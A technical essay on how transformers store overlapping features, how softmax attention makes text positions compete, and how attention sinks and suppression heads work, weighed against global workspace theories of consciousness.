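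The limit of 37 applies to what a simple readout can recover, but the stream contains much more information. Specifying which 37 features out of a million are active takes about 600 bits, while 4,096 numbers at two bytes each take up 65,536 bits. A better method would consider all the features together and find the smallest set that adds up to the observed vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, by a classical result, this kind of recovery requires the width to grow only in proportion to k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. The result does not give the constant of proportionality, but a constant between one and two, using natural logarithms, would allow roughly 250 to 550 active features in our example.

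### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the active features are unrelated. An unlucky combination can cause errors with far fewer active features. For a typical feature in our example, activating the eight others that overlap with it most would push its readout above one half even when it was absent. Guaranteeing correct readouts for every possible combination therefore requires a much larger width, which Garg and colleagues prove must grow almost as fast as k². Giving each readout an offset and an activation function would not help much.

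The feature directions in a trained model are not random. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A readout for "cat" can still ignore "happy" if the readout's direction is at right angles to that of "happy". Training could prevent interference in common combinations this way, but 4,096 dimensions are too few to do so for every combination of a million features. Overlap can also help. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so each strengthens the other's readout. This makes the familiar combination easier to read, but the model must also handle less common ones, such as "Christmas in July".

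Features also differ in strength, and strong ones can obscure weak ones. Interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature at strength 10 causes as much noise as 100 features at strength 1. A feature at strength 0.1 would be hard to detect among 37 at strength 1, because their noise is about as large as its signal. Normalisation does not help, since it scales signal and interference by the same factor.

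A masked feature is still in the stream, however. A more elaborate method can identify the strongest feature, subtract its contribution and then look for the next. Vompa found that this method suits language model activations well because the strengths of their features fall off steeply. Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can perform a related kind of step-by-step recovery. The proof does not establish whether trained models use it, but it means a feature may be available to the model even when a researcher's simple readout misses it.

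All these estimates also assume that there is a right way to count the active features. In principle, a different dictionary of features could describe the same activations and give a different k. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It assumes that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that those features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. Any dictionary with fewer features would then need at least twice as many active features to describe some inputs exactly. On those assumptions, k reflects the model and not just the researcher's choice of dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues have a similar problem when they decompose activations into directions associated with vocabulary tokens. Many decompositions are possible because there are more of these directions than dimensions, so the researchers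 rely on the observation that relatively few of the directions are strongly active at a time.

### Computing with overlapping features

A model has to combine features as well as store them. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, it might need to detect that "keys" is both plural and the subject. If a model used one neuron for each possible pair of features, it would need about 500 billion neurons for a million features.

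*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to detect pairs of active features with far fewer neurons than one per pair. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up the active ones, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. For example, if its subset includes "plural" and "subject", the neuron outputs 0 when only one of them is active and 1 when both are. Other active features in the subset can make this output wrong, so a readout averages over all the neurons whose subsets include both features. Most of the errors average out because few features are active at once and the subsets differ. The number of neurons needed grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of features, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

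In a deep network, small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers that reduce interference before each new calculation. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. When d is 4,096, d^1.5 is 262,144.

The figure of 262,144 leaves out logarithmic factors and the extra width needed when several features are active at once, so it should not be taken as an estimate for Qwen3-8B. Under the theorem, the required width grows with the square of the number of active features. If we ignore the logarithmic factors and take the formula literally, the figure falls to 262 when ten features are active, which is fewer than the stream has dimensions. The theorem describes how capacity grows in very large networks, and it applies to fully connected networks with yes-or-no features. Hänni and colleagues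 also considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

They prove that wide enough networks with random weights also compute these pairwise combinations. A researcher could therefore train a simple readout to detect a feature that the model never uses. This makes finding that a content is readable weaker evidence of a workspace than finding that many later processes act on it.

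A negative connection between two concepts in a model's weights may be a side effect of overlapping directions rather than evidence that the concepts compete. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study connections that appear in the weights because features are in superposition. They came to see these connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example at a time.

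### Interference and the five tests

Superposition produces a kind of scarcity, because simple readouts become unreliable when too many features are active at once. But the limit applies separately at each position, and better recovery methods raise it. It is also much higher than the limit of one representation that Dehaene and Naccache place on the workspace, although a single representation could involve dozens of features.

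The evidence for competition between features is weaker. Activating a random feature raises about half of the other features' readouts and lowers the rest, typically by only 0.016. The overlap between two directions is symmetric, so neither feature has an advantage unless it is stronger. The opposite pairs in the toy models do suppress each other, and a very strong feature can mask weak ones, but there is no general tendency for one feature to exclude others.

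Overload in the stream also looks different from overload in people, who miss targets during the attentional blink. With 100 active features and a threshold of one half, a simple readout would almost always detect all 100 but would also report about 690 that were absent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would nearly eliminate the false alarms but would also miss about ten of the real features. Since all 100 are equally strong in this example, accidental overlaps would determine which ten are missed, regardless of their importance or relevance.

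Error correction could make individual features more all-or-none. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. They call this weak evidence of error correction. Even if models do correct errors, they can do so by suppressing small amounts of noise in each feature, without making one feature's success depend on another's failure.

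The residual stream broadcasts information well, but it does not limit the broadcast to contents that win a competition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that attention heads compress information into parts of the stream that all later layers can read, although only within a forward pass. This applies to everything the heads write, so no losing contents are kept from later layers.

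Interference also does not select features according to current goals. Training fixes the features' directions, so the overlap between any two of them is the same whatever the task, although an instruction earlier in the text can change which features the layers write to the stream. If goals determine which contents get through, the components that write to and read from the stream must select them. Attention is a natural candidate because each head has to divide a fixed total of weight between positions.

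## Softmax attention as a competition between positions

Positions compete for a fixed total of weight in each attention head. Attention is also central to workspace theories, which Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, describe as treating it as a bottleneck that makes contents available for control and report. But attention in a transformer averages vectors, and the shared name does not show that it does the same job as attention in workspace theories.

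### One head, step by step

We can return to "The keys to the cabinet" and suppose that one head at the last position helps the model choose between "is" and "are". To keep the arithmetic short, this made-up head looks at only three of the five positions, uses queries and keys with two numbers instead of 128, and skips the division by the square root of their length.

From the stream at "cabinet", the head computes the query (2, 1). Its keys are (1, 0) at "keys", (0, 1) at "cabinet" and (0, 0) at "to". Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total of 11.11. The shares are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Finally, the head averages the values using these shares. Let the value be 1 for a plural noun, −1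 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else:

0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × (−1) + 0.090 × 0 = 0.42

"Keys" receives the most weight, so the output favours a plural verb, but "cabinet" has weakened the signal. Later layers receive only the weighted average, which would also be 0.42 if the head had put 42% of its weight on "keys" and 58% on "to". Real value vectors have 128 numbers and can keep several contents more or less distinct, but each head still outputs a single average.

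Now suppose the score of "cabinet" rises from 1 to 2. The share of "keys" falls from 0.67 to 0.47, although its own score has not changed. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Linear Attention*, attribute this competition to the denominator, which includes every position's score. For small changes, the loss to position i when the score of position j rises is

∂share(i)/∂score(j) = −share(i) × share(j)

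Slightly raising the score of a position with a tiny share therefore barely reduces the largest share. Competition between two positions is strongest when both already have large shares.

### From soft to hard competition

If all the scores are five times as large, they become 10, 5 and 0, and "keys" gets 0.993 of the weight. The output rises to 0.99, so "cabinet" hardly affects it. Engineers usually describe this sharpening with a temperature θ, which divides the scores:

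share(j) = exp(score(j)/θ) / Σ exp(score(i)/θ)

Multiplying the scores by five is the same as setting the temperature θ to 0.2. As θ approaches zero, the position with the highest score gets all the weight, or positions tied for the highest score split it equally. This limit, known as hard attention, is a winner-take-all rule. At any temperature above zero, every position keeps some weight.

A trained head can approach the limit without a change in temperature, because doubling a query's length doubles every score. Xu and colleagues point out that this lets a model narrow its focus when it is confident. Some designs restrict this by normalising the queries and keys.

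Even a sharp head shifts gradually from one state to another. If all the other positions have equal scores, the leader's share of attention rises from 10% to 90% as its lead in score grows by about 4.4, however many positions there are. Among 1,000 positions, this happens between leads of 4.7 and 9.1. Every share in between is possible, and softmax is applied once, without the feedback that amplifies a content during ignition. Shares could still cluster near 0 and 1 if most leads in practice fall outside that range, but the clustering would then come from the scores rather than from softmax itself.

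### Many weak rivals

A position whose attention score is 10 higher than a rival's gets about 22,000 times as much weight as that rival. If all the rivals tie, this lead gives the position 96% of the weight among 1,000 positions but only 18% among 100,000, because the rivals' small weights add up. To get half the weight, it needs a lead of about 6.9 among 1,000 positions and 11.5 among 100,000.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion. They trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and predict one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384.

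They also prove that dispersion must eventually happen in any transformer built from ordinary layers, softmax attention and a fixed vocabulary. In such a model, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has an upper limit that does not increase with the length of the text. If the gap is δ and the temperature is 1, no position among n can receive more than e^δ/n of the weight. When Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gaps in its heads ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 and averaged 5.7. With a gap of 5.7, one position among 4,000 can receive at most about 7% of the weight. With a gap of 14.8, it can receive over 99%, but this maximum would fall below half at about 2.6 million positions.

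Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues measured the same effect in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained it to name the document in its context that best answers a question. On one set of search queries, it chose correctly 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, but only 0.2% among 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one later layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of that output barely changed. Individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named it, although they also became less reliable as the collection grew.

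The right document can therefore rank first and still have almost no effect. This differs from losing to a stronger rival, as when a tone keeps someone from noticing a letter. In the neuronal version of workspace theory, inhibition should leave one content active however many compete, but a softmax head with enough positions competing may give none of them much weight.

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A lead of 10 among 1,000 positions then becomes 16.7 among 100,000, which is enough to give the leading position 99% of the weight. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, found that models with length-dependent scaling learned faster and were better at finding key information in long texts. Gollapudi and colleagues combined such scaling with a rule that limits how many documents some layers can attend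 to. Accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search method built on the same model. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right rate of scaling depends on how many positions have scores close to the highest. If scores grow too slowly, the top few positions stay unseparated, and if they grow too fast, the weight concentrates on very few positions.

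Switching a trained model to hard attention is riskier, because the wrong position sometimes has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature by an amount that depended on how spread out the weights already were. In their small network, this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates dispersion from errors in the scores themselves, such as small offsets that are harmless among 16 items but decide the result among thousands. A network that compared items directly but counted the results softly fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items. With the same weights and a hard count, it scored at least 99.96% at every size tested, so its learned comparisons were right and the soft count caused the errors. However, Mohsenvand's design keeps a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with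 the cube of the number of items, so it is not a simple replacement for attention over long texts.

Other methods give losing positions a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that one alternative to softmax can keep a constant share of attention on a few high-scoring positions, however many low-scoring ones there are. A simpler approach selects a fixed number of positions and runs softmax only on those. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), does this in a quarter of its layers. In each of these layers, a small scoring network ranks the context in blocks of four tokens, and each position can attend to at most 512 complete blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any unfinished block at the end. In a text of a million tokens, this excludes 99.8% of the context.

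The exclusion did not hurt the model overall. Its average on eight general benchmarks was 76.8, against 75.9 with full attention. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, its score beyond 512,000 tokens rose from 90.1 to 93.0. On a second retrieval test, it scored slightly lower up to 256,000 tokens and higher beyond that. The model needed further training to adapt, since applying the selection without it made the model clearly worse.

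### Choosing nothing

A softmax head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head cannot ignore every position. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Its value vector is usually small, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

Suppose the made-up head also attends to a start marker with a score of 7 and a value of 0. The marker receives 99% of the weight, and the output falls from 0.42 to 0.004. If the score of "keys" then rises from 2 to 11, "keys" receives 98% of the weight and the output rises to 0.98. The marker acts as a sink, which adds a kind of threshold to a competition that otherwise depends only on relative scores. The head's output stays near zero unless another position's score comes close to the sink's.

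In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a real head in Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attended sharply to the previous token when it was an apostrophe, and otherwise attended to the start marker. In their example, the start marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. They also found that 78% of the 16,128 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average, compared with 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

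*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value are both small, but the key gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as many queries. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the value has to be small because when almost all the weight is on one position, the others have too little weight to cancel its contribution. A head could instead spread its weight so that the values cancel out, but in a small training experiment the heads consistently learned to use a sink.

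Softmax itself seems to cause attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model should act only when a trigger appears. It proves that a single-layer softmax model can approach perfect accuracy only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed position, the sink, wherever there is no trigger. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink.

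Sinks may have uses besides letting a head output almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that they stop tokens from mixing so much that their representations become alike. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the representations at other positions much more when the start marker was missing. According to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), sinks carry structured, global information that affects the output. If so, some heads that seem inactive are retrieving useful information.

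Still, the number of heads in a model overstates how many contents arrive at once. In Llama 3.1 405B, only about 3,500 heads fell below the 80% mark, and some of those may also have been mostly inactive. This is a little closer to the few active contents that the theory proposes, although 3,500 is still many.

### Weakening or removing the competition

If attention needed competition to work well, models without it should perform worse. Several designs allow a comparison. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models keep softmax but add a learned term to its denominator, which works like a sink without using up a real position. Gated attention also keeps softmax, but multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position. Sigmoid attention does away with the shared denominator and computes each weight from that position's own score:

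weight(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(j) − b))

Here b is an offset, often set to minus the natural logarithm of the number of positions. The table shows the weight of "keys" in the made-up head under these rules, before and after the score of "cabinet" rises from 1 to 2.

| Rule | Weight of "keys" before | Weight of "keys" after | Total of all weights before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1 |
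| Softmax with a sink term of score 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Softmax with a gate at 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.1 |
| Sigmoid with b = −ln 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.44 |

Only sigmoid attention removes the competition between positions. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters to compare it with softmax (*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, 2024). At the largest size, the sigmoid model averaged 59.6% on a set of English-language tests and the softmax model averaged 59.0%. Researchers have since used sigmoid attention for other purposes, including the models of single-cell biology in *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026).

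With 1 billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens, the sigmoid model was slightly unstable and scored 48.2%, against 49.2% for softmax. Ramapuram and colleagues fixed this by normalising the attention output. With this change, the sigmoid model scored 50.2% and the softmax model 49.4%. The normalisation may bring back some competition, because it rescales the combined output to a standard size, so when one position contributes more, the contributions of the others can shrink. The results therefore show that a model can do without competition between attention weights, but not that it can do without competition altogether.

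Gating gave clearer gains. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added gates to a 15-billion-parameter model. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.76. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. When Qiu and colleagues extended the context of smaller models to 128,000 tokens, those with gates scored 58.8 on RULER and those without scored 31.7. Most gate values were close to zero, and the average was 0.12. *TokenGate* (2026) describes a gate of this kind on the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-2B, a later model.

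Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that a gate leaves the sum-to-one rule in place, because it acts only after softmax has divided the weight. Positions still compete within each head, but the head no longer needs a sink to produce little output. Their method rescales the weights and adds a small amount to all of them to reduce winner-take-all behaviour. In their experiments, it trained more stably and scored better than standard softmax or a learned sink term.

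Linear attention, which three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use, also lacks a shared denominator. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it worse at picking one good match out of many. In the Qwen team's tests, however, a model that mixed linear and full attention beat a model with only full attention on eight of nine benchmarks. Entries in the linear layers compete differently, because these layers keep a summary of fixed size. Before adding an entry, the layer computes what the summary already returns for that key and corrects the difference, so entries with similar keys tend to overwrite each other. The fixed size limits how much the layer can store, whereas softmax limits only the weight that a head can give to what the cache stores.

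### Heads, modules and human attention

Softmax attention passes the test for rivalry, but the competitors are positions in the text rather than specialist processes. A position can hold many contents. A head's value matrix, fixed by training, determines which of them the head passes on, so two contents at the same position do not compete within that head.

Two positions with the same content also don't really compete. If the word "keys" appeared twice in our example, with a score of 2 each time, each copy would get a share of 0.40 instead of 0.67, but the head's output would rise from 0.42 to 0.65 because the copies' contributions add up. This fits the theory better than it may seem, since Dehaene describes the winner as a coalition of processors.

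The heads in a standard transformer do not compete with one another either. The 32 heads in a layer of Qwen3-8B can each give the most weight to a different position, and a strong match in one head takes no weight away from the others. Xu and colleagues built a version of linear attention in which softmax divides weight between heads as well, and it improved several existing models, particularly at retrieval.

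A position's loss is also temporary, because another head, a later layer or the next token's query can still select it. This is closer to reading a printed page, where the reader can go back to skipped words, than to watching a rapid stream of letters, where a missed letter cannot be seen again.

Theories of human selective attention are a closer match than the blink. In the theory of biased competition, which the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995, objects in view compete for a response from the visual system, and the current task biases the competition towards the relevant ones. When two objects fall within the area that one visual neuron covers, its response often lies between those it would give to each alone. Attending to one object moves the response towards the one it would give to that object alone. An attention head also produces a weighted average, and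 its query acts like the bias. Since the model computes the query from the current state of the residual stream, an instruction earlier in the text can change which position gets the most weight.

*SSA* (2025) describes how a very large input can draw nearly all of a head's weight to one token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. This is a fault in a model, but it resembles the bottom-up attention that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini include in their conditions. Normandale and colleagues describe several accounts of human attention that are more graded than the neuronal theory. These accounts treat attention as an ordering of priorities, with some contents at the centre and others at the edge, which is close to how softmax divides weight among positions.

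In later work, Duncan and others proposed that an object that gains the advantage in one brain system tends to gain it in others, so that the whole brain settles on the same object. Transformers have no built-in mechanism for this, but training can produce a similar result. In the small document collections that Gollapudi and colleagues tested, a single document supplied 91% of one layer's attention output, combined across 16 heads. This is good evidence that separate heads can converge on the same document, although the model was trained specifically to find one document.

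Sparse attention fits the analogy more closely. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all the heads in a sparse layer share one selection of tokens, so selecting one block can exclude another for the whole layer. The selection has a sharp cut-off and depends on the current query. But it has room for 2,048 tokens, and each position and each sparse layer makes a new selection. Although the selection is a limited-capacity stage, excluded tokens can bypass it and affect the output through the linear layers.

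The heads add everything they retrieve to the residual stream, even when it conflicts. In the cabinet example, one head might retrieve "plural" from "keys" while another retrieves "singular" from "cabinet". Softmax operates within each head, so it cannot resolve a conflict between the two. If the model resolves it before choosing a verb, it must do so by combining or suppressing signals after the heads have read them.

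## Suppression between rival signals inside the layers

In the neuronal version of workspace theory, a conflict between "plural" and "singular" would end with one signal inhibiting the other. Researchers have found several components in trained transformers that lower the score of a candidate answer. This suppression would resemble competition for a workspace only if it came from the rival candidate and also made the losing candidate hard to use for other purposes.

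### Mary, John and the repeated name

The best-known early example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

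To trace how it did this, they ran the model on a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names. They then copied one head's output from that run into the original run, but only along one path to a later component. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, that path carried information the model needed. This led them to a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) of 26 attention heads.

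Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four others pick up that signal at the last position. They are called S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence. They do this by changing the queries of the "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. The name movers then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads, attention shifted back towards the first "John".

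This inhibition acts before the model copies a name, much as a workspace would keep out losing content. But the model suppresses "John" because that name occurs twice, and would do so however weakly it represented "Mary". The softmax inside each name mover then raises attention to "Mary" as attention to "John" falls. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, the S-inhibition heads also attended to its second mention, and the model scored "John" higher than "Mary" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. In a workspace, the stronger content would suppress the weaker one, whereas these heads suppress names that are repeated.

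Similar heads may exist in later models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) lists candidates in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. In each model, the top candidate gave roughly half its attention to the subject's name, 3.7 to 8.1 times as much as to the other name. This attention pattern does not prove that the head causes the model's answer.

### Turning down the favourite

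Two other heads in the GPT-2 circuit lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the model's predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love". L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its score at the output. With made-up scores of 5 for "love" and 4 for "war", and no other candidates, the final softmax would give "love" a probability of 73%. If the head subtracts 2 from the score of "love", "war" gets the 73% instead, although its own score is unchanged.

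McDougall and colleagues checked each step in the head's weights. When they used a word's output direction as the query, the head's best match was that same word for 95.7% of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a word the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. When they removed everything the head did except attending to predicted words and suppressing them, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They did not work out what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context.

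This suppression applies to almost any word, so it is much more general than a rule about names. Copy suppression also works against a winner-take-all outcome because, unlike ignition, it weakens a leading candidate and so helps the next one. L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most of the model's heads make it more so.

 

Some attention heads suppress the token that is currently most likely. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report in *The Hydra Effect* that late MLP layers tend to do the same.

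Copying and its suppression also develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked performance on a naming task in three Pythia models, which are open-weight and have saved versions from many stages of training. The models learned to copy the wrong name before they learned to suppress it, and in between they did worse than chance. This may be because suppression becomes useful only once there is copying to correct, but the order could also come from the training data.

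### A remembered fact against the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that the same two GPT-2 heads play a role when a fact learned in training conflicts with the prompt. It used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". The copied word scored higher in 96% of cases.

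Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it raised or lowered. Several heads raised "Google". L10H7 and a head in the last layer, L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the total effect against it. These two heads did not directly raise "Apple", but attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score. Removing both heads cut the fact's share of wins from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised that share to about 50%.

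Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment with corrected data and more models. The table shows how often the fact won before and after researchers adjusted the relevant heads.

| Model and prompt | Study | Fact wins before | Fact wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated sentence | Ortu and colleagues | 4% | 50% |
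| Pythia 6.9B, repeated sentence | Ortu and colleagues | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, question | Dotsinski and colleagues | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | Dotsinski and colleagues | 15% | 22% |

Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence increased factual answers about as much as adjusting the heads did. The 94% figure excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the adjusted model gave neither answer. Dotsinski and colleagues could not find a small set of heads that determined the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Either the computation is more spread out in that model or their method missed the heads responsible, so the GPT-2 circuit is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

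In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress only false statements or copying in general. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one and boosted the same heads. GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with a fivefold boost and below 70% with a tenfold one. The heads therefore suppress copied words, including true ones.

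They also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject itself contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With a tenfold boost, the model gave the right answer 71% of the time on those prompts but only 23% on the others, where it gave neither rival answer 45% of the time. Suppressing one of the two answers does not necessarily make the model give the other, because the rest of the vocabulary is still competing.

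Other studies have looked for a more general mechanism that resolves conflicts between memory and context. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work found that heads favouring one source can switch to the other when the conflict changes slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) searched for a universal circuit and found suggestive results, but it selected heads with a coarse threshold and left MLPs largely unexamined. In models that combine text and images, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) traces conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge to a few heads in the upper layers. These heads become active specifically during such conflicts, when attention favours the picture and MLPs favour what the model learned in training.

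*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), in its review of earlier research, describes the best candidate for control by current goals, a single direction in one layer. Researchers found it after fine-tuning models to choose between the context and prior knowledge. Adjusting it continuously changes how much the model relies on the context, so it could carry out an instruction about which source to trust. This control would be a matter of degree, and it applies only to the balance between two kinds of source, not to selection among all the contents in the network.

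A model can also fail to use an answer it has learned when the context contains no competing answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six language models that could answer a question correctly when it appeared alone. When an unrelated passage came first, the models failed to use the learned answer in over 60% of cases. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, doesn't name another director for *The Dark Knight*, so this looks more like general interference from context than competition between two candidate answers.

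### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some suppression affects whether a model answers at all. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and that features for known entities switch this refusal off, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*. Other researchers found matching features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and confirmed their role by intervening on them, but tested only English.

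When someone asks which sport a famous athlete plays, the athlete's name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the model's default "can't answer" response so that it can name the sport. With an invented name, nothing suppresses that response, and the model declines.

This arrangement is more general than the circuit for Mary and John, because the same refusal can block answers about athletes, cities or books. In that respect it resembles a gate, but one that responds to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the answer. A model could recognise an author, switch off the refusal and still have no stored fact about where the author was born. The features also control whether the model gives an answer, but they don't determine which fact about the athlete it gives.

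### Layers that undo the layer below

Suppression may be more widespread than these separate circuits suggest. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven model families, the additions from adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions on average, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. The opposition between adjacent layers was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued.

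When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first. They also estimated how the second layer responds to a small change in each direction. In the directions where the first layer had written most, the responses clustered around two values. The second layer subtracted about as much as the first had added in some of these directions, and added about half that amount in others.

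Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer activates several features and the next suppresses those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might activate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might suppress "hundred" and "thousand".

Even if this account is right, rejection differs from losing a competition. Where the second layer cancels a direction completely, doubling the proposal also doubles the correction, so a stronger proposal is still cancelled, at least in this approximation. The context could also rule out "hundred" and "thousand" separately, without any inhibition from "million".

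### Normalisation as rivalry

The normalisation step before each sub-layer builds one kind of rivalry into every layer. If the features point at right angles to one another and we set the total length to 1, each strength s becomes

normalised s(i) = s(i) / √(Σ s(j)²)

Two features with strengths of 3 and 4 have a combined length of 5, and dividing by that length gives 0.60 and 0.80. If the second rises to 8, the first falls to 0.35, even though its original strength is still 3. The table adds a third feature of strength 12 to show what happens when the stream carries more features.

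| Strengths in the stream | Strengths after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 3 and 8 | 0.35 and 0.94 |
| 3, 4 and 12 | 0.23, 0.31 and 0.92 |
| 3, 8 and 12 | 0.20, 0.54 and 0.81 |

The squares in each row of the right-hand column sum to 1, apart from rounding, so the features compete for a fixed total, much as positions do under softmax. But normalisation leaves the ratio between the features unchanged, so it does not by itself favour either one. In the second row, the second feature is 2.7 times as strong as the first before and after the division. The competition is also weaker when the stream contains a lot of other material. Doubling the second feature reduces the first's normalised strength by 41% when the two are alone, but by only 12% when the third is present.

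Normalisation can have sharper effects when a threshold follows it. An MLP neuron that responds only to values above 0.5 would detect the first feature at 0.60 but not at 0.35. If later layers kept amplifying whatever cleared the threshold, one feature could eventually dominate the rest. The threshold and the amplification would then determine which feature dominated, while normalisation would make it harder for several features to clear the threshold together.

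### Winning by addition

A candidate word can also become the model's top prediction without suppressing its rivals. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads read the relation and raised the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". A third group did both, and MLPs further raised the scores of words that fitted the relation.

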